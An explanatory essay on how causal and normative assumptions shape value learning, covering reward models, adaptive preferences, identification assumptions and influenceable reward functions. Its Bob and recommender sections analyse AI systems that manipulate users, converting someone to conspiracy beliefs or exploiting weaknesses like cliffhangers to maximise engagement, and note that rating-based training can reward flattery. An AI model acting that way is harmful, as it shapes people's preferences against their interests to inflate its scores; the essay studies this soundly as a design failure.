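# How causal assumptions carry value judgments when AI systems infer what people want

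## Inferring values from behaviour: the basic ideas

Value learning means inferring what a person values from their behaviour, statements or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. A calendar assistant does this in a small way when it learns which meetings someone keeps moving. People cannot write down everything they care about in a form a machine could follow, so designers have the machine estimate it from evidence. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, calls this the value learning problem, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the term.

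People's upbringing, the information they had and the jobs that were open to them all affect what they want. A system therefore needs assumptions about cause and effect to separate what a person values from what circumstances have led them to accept. More data or a better experiment can settle some of these assumptions. Others are normative, meaning that they concern what ought to count or matter, and no further causal evidence would settle them. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both can appear as the same kind of line in a statistical model.

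### From choices to scores

In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a program learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: the program starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, connect this to the economists' idea of revealed preference, on which a person's choices show what the person prefers. Since nobody chooses perfectly, most systems assume a looser link, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are only more likely choices:

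P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here c is an option, E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one job is worth 1 unit more to the person than another. With β = 0 the person picks the better job half the time, with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. An analyst who fixes β at 1 can do the calculation in reverse and conclude that someone who picks a job 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than the alternative.

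A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or answers by how much people presumably prefer them. Developers of language models fit one to pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

P(the person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The model is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Fitting it means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

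*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) constructs comparisons from moments when a human takes over from a robot, rather than from questionnaires. The method treats the corrected behaviour as preferred to the behaviour it replaced, and uses the timing of the takeover to draw further comparisons among the things the robot did just before. This is an ingenious use of the data, and it shows how much a designer has to assume before treating a physical movement as evidence of a preference.

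### Why a system might look past expressed preferences

People's choices don't always reflect their preferences, most simply because people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people react to how a choice is framed, misjudge high and low probabilities, and often settle for an option that is good enough. These errors are systematic, so a model that treats them as random noise will infer the wrong preferences.

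People also learn, so someone new to a city who eats badly for a month hasn't revealed a taste for bad food. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note that inverse reinforcement learning assumes an approximately optimal human, and they study what an observer can infer about someone who is still improving. They prove guarantees for some models of the learner and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

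Neither reason applies when a person holds a preference steadily and pursues it competently, but holds it because little else was ever open to her. A preference shaped by restricted options in this way is called an adaptive preference. The usual illustration is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, the theorist who brought the fable into this debate, had an unconscious process in mind, as Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

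Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes the real case of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also a part of women's lives that she had to put up with. She later left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. A reward model fitted to her choices during the marriage would have scored staying above leaving. That ranking would have accurately described her behaviour, but hardly anyone would want an assistant to act on it.

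Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such preferences. Elster's account concerns only how the preference arose. Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes, also considers what the preference is for. On her definition, the preference must conflict with the person's basic flourishing, have formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and be one we don't think she would have formed in better conditions. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader warns that treating adaptation as a lack of autonomy is especially likely to make outsiders discount what deprived people say about their own lives. The dispute matters for value learning because a system that overrides some preferences in favour of others needs a way to tell which are authentic, meaning that they count as the person's own for the purpose at hand. Elster and Khader would not pick out the same ones.

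Robeyns reports a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay. This is consistent with adaptation, but also with teenagers wanting more schooling and judging, perhaps correctly, that it would pay them less than it paid others. Khader warns that an observer can see a damaged preference where there is really an external constraint or a reasonable trade-off between two goods. David Clark, reviewing the evidence in development studies, finds only limited support for the adaptation argument. A system can therefore overlook adaptation or see it where there is none, and telling the explanations apart requires claims about what caused what.

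### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

Statisticians state causal claims with potential outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Let A = 1 if a person enrols and A = 0 if not, and let Y be the person's later employment. Each person then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the employment she would have if enrolled, and Y(0), the employment she would have if not. The effect of the programme on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes both numbers for the same person, since she either enrols or doesn't, so researchers usually settle for the average over a population:

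average causal effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

This average is one possible estimand, the exact quantity a study or system sets out to estimate, chosen before the method. A different estimand can give a different answer from the same facts. In an example that Wang and colleagues repeat, someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As a general policy, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads, so the average effect of switching to tails is zero. But on this flip, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. "What would Vasanti have wanted with more options?" resembles the question about the lost bet, because it concerns one person whose actual history is already known. Answering such questions usually takes stronger assumptions than estimating an average does, and even a randomised experiment cannot confirm them.

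A causal diagram makes causal assumptions explicit. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect. The arrows never form a loop, because a variable cannot cause itself.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. In the training example, motivated people may be likelier to enrol and likelier to find work anyway:

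enrolment ← motivation → employment

The textbook by Hernán and Robins, *Causal Inference* (2024), shows how a simple comparison can mislead, using 20 imaginary heart patients. Of the 13 who receive a transplant, 7 die (54%); of the 7 who do not, 3 die (43%). The operation looks harmful, but patients in critical condition were more likely to receive it. The apparent harm disappears when the analyst compares patients in the same condition. Two thirds of the critical patients die with or without a transplant, and a quarter of the others die either way.

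A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, draws the case like this, with a further arrow straight from sex to admission:

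sex → choice of department → admission

Comparing men and women within each department removes the part of the difference in their admission rates that arises because they apply to different departments. This may suit an analyst who wants to know how each department treats its applicants, but it omits part of the total effect of sex on admission.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think causal arrows can hide another kind of relationship, in which a feature partly makes up the thing studied instead of causing it or being caused by it. Such a feature is called a constituent. For example, having two hydrogen atoms is part of being a water molecule, not a cause of it. They argue that belief in the resurrection is likewise part of Catholicism and neither a cause nor an effect of it, at least when we mean the religion and not how one person came to join it. An analyst who "controls for" that belief to find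 the effect of being Catholic is no longer asking a clear question, because it is unclear what Catholicism would be without it. They think the same is true of much of what researchers treat as effects of sex.

Some researchers think diagrams may still be able to represent constitutive links. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) marks these links with circular arrowheads to distinguish them from causal ones, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to represent them within a causal framework. Better notation would not settle disagreements about where a constitutive view applies. The 2025 paper notes that people who accept such a view of gender may reject it for race.

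### Three identification assumptions

Besides a diagram, an analyst needs identification assumptions, which, if true, let her compute the estimand from the available data. Three of these assumptions are standard. L denotes the measured background variables, such as the heart patients' condition.

Consistency links the imagined outcomes to the recorded ones. The outcome we observe for a person is her potential outcome under the treatment she actually had:

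Y = Y(a) whenever A = a

This assumption fails when the "treatment" is vague, even though it sounds obvious. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who gains 20 kilograms. He might have a fatal heart attack if he gained the weight by exercising less, but not if he gained it by eating more, so "his outcome under a 20-kilogram gain" has no definite meaning. They say that states such as low socioeconomic status often have the same problem. An upbringing with few opportunities surely does too, since a closed factory, a discriminatory employer and a strict father can each restrict a child's options.

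No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same measured background, who gets which treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under either:

Y(a) ⊥ A | L for each a

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Randomisation ensures this independence by design. Outside an experiment, nobody can verify it, because that would require the missing data on how untreated people would have fared under treatment.

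Positivity requires that every kind of person in the population has some chance of each treatment:

P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every a and every l that occurs

If doctors always operated on critical patients, there would be no untreated critical patients to learn from. Unlike the previous assumption, this one can sometimes be checked against the data.

When all three assumptions hold, the analyst can compute the average causal effect by adjusting for L. This means taking the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people at each level of L, then averaging those differences, weighted by how common each level is. The assumptions don't determine which effect is worth knowing.

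### A career assistant and a thousand people

Suppose a company builds an AI career assistant that suggests job openings. To suggest the right ones, it has to estimate how much people value promotion. It observes 1,000 people, half of whom grew up with restricted job opportunities and half with wide ones. It also records whether each person has close ties to a traditional local community and whether they are seeking promotion. All the numbers are invented.

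| Opportunities while growing up | Close ties to a traditional local community | People | Share seeking promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Yes | 400 | 20% |
| Restricted | No | 100 | 50% |
| Wide | Yes | 100 | 40% |
| Wide | No | 400 | 70% |

The shares describe behaviour. What they imply about value depends on whether one sees the community ties as, say, a background condition, a result of having few options, or part of who these people are. Before the assistant can turn the table into advice, it needs an answer to each of four questions, whether its designers supply one deliberately or leave it buried in a default setting:

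1. What should it adjust for? It could compare only people with the same community ties, or ignore the ties altogether.
2. What should it compare people's actual preferences with? The alternative history or condition is the counterfactual baseline, and a childhood with wide opportunities is only one candidate.
3. Which influences should it remove? A distorting influence is a cause of a preference whose effect the system takes out before giving the preference authority. Lack of opportunity may qualify; a grandmother's advice may not.
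4. Which signal should it trust? Job applications, answers to a survey and a person's verdict after a year in the higher post can all disagree. Whichever one the system assumes to show what the person values, and uses to calibrate the others, is its anchor.

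## What the data leave undetermined

Whether the career assistant could answer these four questions by watching more people depends on where the difficulty lies, because inferring a value from data takes three steps. The designers first choose the estimand, the quantity they want to know. It might be how much a user values promotion today, or how much she would value it if she had grown up with more options. The second step is identification, which means finding assumptions under which unlimited data of the available kind would determine that quantity. The last step is estimation, which means calculating an answer from the limited data they have.

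More data make estimates more precise. In the table of 1,000 people, the 40% figure for people with wide opportunities and close community ties comes from only 100 people, so its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 such people, it would be about half a point.

In the Boltzmann model, more data of the same kind do not help separate what a person values from β, which measures how reliably she chooses the better option. Someone who picks job A over job B 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more if β = 1, but her choices determine only β multiplied by the difference in value. Job A could equally be worth 4 units more to a careless person with β = 0.25, or 1 unit less to a person with β = −1, who tends to pick whatever is worse for her. A million further choices would give a more exact rate but would not rule out any of the three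 explanations. A new kind of evidence might help, such as a test of how carefully she chooses when money is at stake, but interpreting the results would require assuming that she wants the money.

Data don't choose the estimand at all. The user's job applications are the same whichever question the designers decide to ask about her.

### One behaviour, many preferences

The trouble with β is an instance of a general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write a person's behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function:

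p(R) = π

The reward function R scores the person's options by how much she wants them. The policy π is the complete rule for what she does in every situation. The planner p turns her wants into actions, and includes all her biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so their result holds however much behaviour a system records.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

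Suppose a woman can accept or decline a promotion, and she accepts. Three of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe fit what she did:

| Planner | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Resulting behaviour | Advice that would serve this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest value | 1 | 0 | Accepts | Accept |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Accepts | Decline |
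| Indifferent: accepts whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Accepts | Either |

Watching her make other choices doesn't help, because the same construction works for each of them. Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the same option still ranks highest. One environment may reveal too little about what a rational person wants, but an observer can watch that person in more environments. When the person's rationality is also unknown, the rewards that fit the behaviour can rank different options highest, and watching more environments doesn't settle which rewards are right.

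Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and others, which implies that, whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. With rewards between −1 and 1, the wrong advice on a single choice can lead to a loss of 2. A machine that hedges by tossing a coin still loses 1 on average in the worst case.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

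Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many curves fit the same points, does not rule out silly explanations such as the anti-rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The silly pairs come very close to this minimum. For example, a programmer can build the rational pair, which treats all of a person's mistakes as things she wanted, just by scoring whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, then adding a search for the highest score.

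A believable pair has to contain more detail, including people's biases. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay for something. A believable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A rule that rewards simplicity therefore favours explanations that omit these details.

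Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that believable pairs are always more complex. Their argument about opposites is firmer. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, then so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function, and reversing both adds only roughly two minus signs. So even if we found the right pair by looking for simple ones, simplicity would hardly help us choose between that pair and its opposite. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair takes a single character to write.

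People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Their usage is broader than the one introduced earlier because it includes some assumptions that evidence other than behaviour might settle.

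The paper's poker example shows how opposite preferences can produce the same action. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him, think from his confidence that he will probably win, and call to flatter him with a big victory. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her code estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what its variables stood for. That is much harder to work out for a human brain. The theorem therefore concerns what behaviour can reveal, and it doesn't make preferences unknowable. It also leaves open whether value judgments must fill the gap.

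### How much the assumptions have to supply

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the gap in terms of information:

H(R, p) > H(π)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The reward function and planner together determine the policy, but several pairs can produce the same policy, so knowing the policy leaves some uncertainty about which pair produced it. If the three pairs in the promotion example were equally likely, an observer who knew that the woman accepts would still need log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to identify the right pair. On their account, a system can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, and normative assumptions have to take the place of labels.

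Some of the assumptions Gorman and Armstrong have in mind are so ordinary that nobody would think to write them down, for example that a red-faced person shouting insults is angry and that this is not a good thing. Some rank a person's preferences, such as by putting moral values above matters of taste, or correct them by removing unconscious prejudice. Others extend preferences to situations the person has never met. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too complex to write by hand, and they note that programmers may add such assumptions without realising it when they correct "obvious" errors in the data.

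They also simulate a video recommender. Each imaginary user has five tastes, in things like genre and storyline, and five weaknesses for tricks such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches a video to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is its distance from the user's weaknesses. A recommender that knows both and picks the video most likely to hold the user succeeds about 77% of the time. One that picks the best match to the user's tastes succeeds only about 46% of the time. Yet users gain about 3 units of value from the second recommender and lose about 2.4 from the first, once the simulation counts what else they could have done with the time.

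Gorman and Armstrong decided beforehand which features in their simulation were tastes and which were weaknesses. Treating finished videos as a sign of value ranks these recommenders in the wrong order only because of that decision. The formula treats the two distances identically, so swapping the labels would reverse the meaning of the results without changing any viewing record.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

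Even a system that knew exactly what a person wanted at every moment would face a problem if those wants changed over time, and a greater one if the system itself caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case.

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything in her head that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has two main ingredients:

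T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

T is the probability that taking action a in situation s, when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, so it is a causal model of how the system's actions affect the world and the person. R_θ is the score the person in state θ would give any such step, including one that happens while she is in another state. A decision process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

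In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to that state. By his original preferences, each showing is worth −100 and doing nothing is worth 10. By his influenced preferences, each showing is worth +100 and doing nothing is worth −100. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

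| Whose scores count | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's influenced preferences | −300 | 300 |
| Those he has at each step | 30 | 100 |

The two versions of Bob disagree completely, so the example is normatively ambiguous. One possible compromise is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time. The system then does best by converting him, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step. With only two steps, it would do better to leave him alone, for a total of 20 rather than 0.

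Carroll and colleagues use a second example to test the intuition, which most readers will share, that the influenced Bob's opinion shouldn't count. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired and +100 when energised. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and would object. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards correspond exactly to Bob's, but here the influence looks rather attractive, and one could say that energised Diana is her better self.

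Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right. It might be paternalistic, and they rate it as hard to assess. But if the right answer for Diana differs from the right answer for Bob, no general rule that looks only at the mathematical structure can get both right. An objector can reply that the model is incomplete because it omits, say, the fact that conspiracy theories tend to be false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete models, and answer that designers can't expect to capture everything relevant in numbers. The objection is fair, but someone still has to decide that falsehood is the difference that matters before adding it to the model.

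### Eight rules for choosing whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules a designer might adopt. Several of them refer to the *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step. They also use this policy to define influence. A system influences someone if her reward functions develop differently from how they would have under inaction. In the table, Bob starts with his original preferences, and the system has at least three steps to work with except under the myopic rule.

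| Rule | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences |
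| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step under inaction | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | The system leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | The system leaves him alone | Still allows quick forms of influence, such as clickbait |
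| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | The system leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks approximates real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues caution that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

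Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when both the person's original and influenced selves prefer that it do nothing. In another of their examples, the original self scores doing nothing 5 and being influenced 0, while the influenced self scores them 25 and 20. Over three steps, the system can total 45 by influencing the person twice and then stopping, but only 15 by never influencing them, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. Adding the two selves' scores makes sense only if both use the same scale. The original Bob cannot protect himself by exaggerating his objection, because the influenced Bob could exaggerate too.

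Making a system more short-sighted isn't a reliable fix either. It removes forms of influence that need many steps or take time to work, but clickbait works in one step and does its damage later, when users stop trusting the recommendations. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Initial reward fails less obviously. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant serving his initial preferences encourages him to become one, and he then rates his life at −10 per step while the assistant urges him on. Carroll and colleagues count this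 as undesirable, but acknowledge that readers may reject their verdicts. Someone who thinks a life's ambition can be worth more than happiness may disagree with this one.

### Giving every version of a person a veto

ParetoUD is their own proposal and the most cautious of the eight. It starts from *unambiguous desirability*, which requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the system's policy at least as highly as inaction:

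EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as scored by R_θ, and π_noop is the inaction policy. The test avoids comparing scores between selves, since each self compares only its own two totals. Inaction always passes because it is as good as itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore add Pareto efficiency, which requires the system to choose a passing policy such that no other passing policy is better for some self without being worse for another.

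With Bob, the rule leaves only inaction, since his original self rates always showing the content at −300 and doing nothing at 30. The rule does better with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all rank staying stuck as the worst outcome, so a system may encourage either career, and Pareto efficiency rules out doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this framework, is therefore wrong that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, though it is right that the rule would often recommend inaction. The rule still doesn't determine which career to encourage, and that may be the decision Taylor wanted help with.

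Which policies are acceptable also depends on which selves can veto them. Carroll and colleagues count only the cognitive states that some policy of the system could bring about. An ideal, fully informed Taylor whom no policy could produce could also veto policies if she were included, but we can't tell from the actual Taylor's behaviour whether to include her.

### If the causal model were complete

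This analysis assumes throughout that the system has every reward function and every transition probability. No real system does, but Carroll and colleagues rightly say that the assumption makes their conclusion stronger. T specifies exactly what each action would do to Bob, and R_θ specifies exactly how each version of Bob would judge it, but neither specifies which version the system should serve.

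The same problem arises with Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years before leaving. Her later approval could presumably have been used to justify an assistant that helped her leave earlier, but Bob's later approval can also be used to justify a system that converts him. If one intervention is good and the other bad, something other than later approval must explain the difference, perhaps how each change came about or what each person's life is like afterwards.

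The examples are tiny, with two or three actions each, and Carroll and colleagues chose the rewards to be plausible. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. In many real cases a person's past and future selves will agree well enough. Carroll and colleagues also note that their reward functions can't directly represent a person's views about changing from one set of preferences to another. Including these views might help with people like Diana, who could tell the trainer in advance that she is happy for it to push her. It would help less with Bob if his original self rejected the conversion and his converted self was glad of it.

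Later work has not solved this problem. *Constructive Alignment* also holds that the goal of alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which evolving preferences should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants often treat a user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target. It also reports a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems influence the way preferences develop. That proposal still requires a choice, but about which influences to allow instead of which preferences should count.

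*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses evidence from people whose moral preferences researchers tracked over time to examine which of a person's preferences an AI system should align with when they shift. Repeated measurements can help show whether someone has changed her mind or just answers inconsistently. This is a problem of identification and estimation, which better data can reduce. But if she has changed her mind, a designer still has to decide whether the system should follow her new view, her old one or some mixture of the two.

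## Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who are alike in that variable and then combining the comparisons. Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot and wants to know whether users are happier with technical answers, full of doctors' terms, or with plain ones. It has one rating from each of 1,000 users and knows which of them are medical experts. In this invented example, the ratings look like this:

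| User | Answer received | People | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Technical | 160 | 90% |
| Expert | Plain | 40 | 60% |
| Layperson | Technical | 80 | 30% |
| Layperson | Plain | 720 | 60% |

Overall, 70% of the people who got a technical answer were satisfied, against 60% of those who got a plain one. But two thirds of the technical answers went to experts, who like them. To adjust for expertise, an analyst takes four steps:

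1. Split the users into experts and laypeople.
2. Subtract within each group. Technical answers do 30 percentage points better among experts and 30 points worse among laypeople.
3. Weight each difference by the group's share of all users, which is 20% for experts and 80% for laypeople.
4. Add the results: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−30) = −18.

In symbols, with A = 1 for a technical answer, Y for satisfaction and L for expertise:

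effect = Σ_l P(L = l) · (E[Y | A = 1, L = l] − E[Y | A = 0, L = l])

If expertise is the only confounder, giving everyone technical answers instead of plain ones would lower satisfaction by 18 points, even though satisfaction in the raw figures was 10 points higher with technical answers.

The choice of L depends partly on facts. Expertise belongs in L because it affects both which answers people receive and how they rate them. Reading time is probably a mediator, since technical answers take longer to read. Adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect the company wants to measure.

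Designers who want to find out what a person values also have to decide which influences on her choices, such as her training or her religion, to adjust for. If they call an influence a confounder or a nuisance, they treat its effect as noise around her preference and try to work out what she would choose without it. Calling it a constituent means treating its effect as part of the preference, so removing it would remove some of what they set out to measure. For example, a doctor's liking for technical answers could be a professional habit or could come from knowing what a good answer has to contain, and the data would be the same in either case.

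### Preference labels as experimental outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose formula for reward models appeared earlier, treat every comparison between two answers as a small experiment. The treatment is the triple (x, y, y′), meaning a prompt and two answers. The outcome is a label L, which is 1 if the person picks y and 0 if she picks y′. (L no longer stands for background variables here.) Each person has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for every triple she could have seen, but researchers observe only the few she did see. The earlier formula gives the probability that a potential label is 1. If consistency, no unmeasured confounding and positivity hold, then

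E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is how often people would pick y if researchers showed this triple to everyone, and the right side is how often the people who actually saw it picked y. Even with unlimited data, researchers can infer from the labels only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt wouldn't change anyone's choice.

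Positivity can't hold literally, since nobody can show people every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features captures everything in a text that affects its reward. Some features describe the prompt, such as its topic, and others describe the answer, such as its correctness, style or length. If every combination of features occurs in the data, a model can predict how people would judge a new text from how they judged texts with the same features. This works only if the features are chosen correctly. Leaving out a feature that matters biases the result, and including one that merely occurs alongside one that matters can mislead the model in new situations.

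They tested how much missing combinations harm a reward model, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, labelled pairs of answers accordingly, and hid the scores from the reward model. Their four training sets of 15,000 comparisons differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated.

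As the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new comparisons resembling the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Only these conflicts show which quality matters more, and in a simplified version of the set-up their share of all pairs drops from half at a correlation of 0 to about 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback data is 0.63, so the problem is realistic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it statistical because unlimited data would eventually include enough conflicts. They also knew which reward was right, because they had chosen the weights themselves.

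### When users write their own prompts

Companies often collect preference data by letting a user type a question and pick the better of two answers. The people who judge one kind of answer may then differ from the people who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar represent the difference with a variable C, which covers things like a user's expertise or aims:

prompt ← C → reward

The medical chatbot example is adapted from theirs. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, which leads to complex, jargon-heavy answers, and they also tend to prefer such answers. A model that doesn't adjust for C may predict that people in general like jargon.

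Their main experiment uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group wrote prompts asking for assistance, while the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. An earlier research team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a harmlessness judgment on an ordinary request. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary ρ, the share of the 30,000 training comparisons in which the type of prompt matched the user's objective. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt's type is unrelated to the objective, and at ρ = 1 the objective determines it.

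They compared three reward models, all of which received the user's objective. The base model takes it in alongside the text. The multihead model first reduces the text to a common set of features, then scores them separately for each objective. The adversarial model adds a second network that predicts the user's objective from those features, and training changes the features so as to make that prediction fail. The purpose is to stop the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. On prompts that did not match the user's objective, the models predicted the label this often:

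| ρ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The adversarial model does better than the base model when some mismatched examples remain (by 3 points at ρ = 0.9), but not when none do. On matching prompts it scores between 66.3% and 68.4% throughout, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would not notice the problem.

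These models also had each user's objective, which real systems usually lack. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for short reasons, inferring their aims from their history or demographic information, and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. These are good ways to address ignorance about causes.

The adversarial method assumes that information about the type of prompt can be discarded. But requests for a cake recipe and a poison recipe may call for different standards, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar themselves argue that features of the prompt can rarely be ignored. They want training to keep whatever affects the reward and discard the rest, which is hard when the type of prompt both affects the reward and correlates with the user's objective.

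### Averaging over experts and laypeople

Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, because expertise would no longer affect which answers a person sees. Experts and laypeople would still disagree, so the result would depend on the proportion of each in the trial. A randomised trial of the medical chatbot on its present users would give −18 directly, while the same trial on equal numbers of experts and laypeople would give 0.

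Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating what each group prefers, E[L(x; y, y′) | C = c], because a model tuned to the average may serve some groups badly. For the chatbot, this gives +30 for one group and −30 for the other. A company that has to choose one style for everybody must still decide how much weight to give each group. Technical answers score higher overall if each expert counts for more than four laypeople, but the company can't determine from the ratings whether an expert should count that much.

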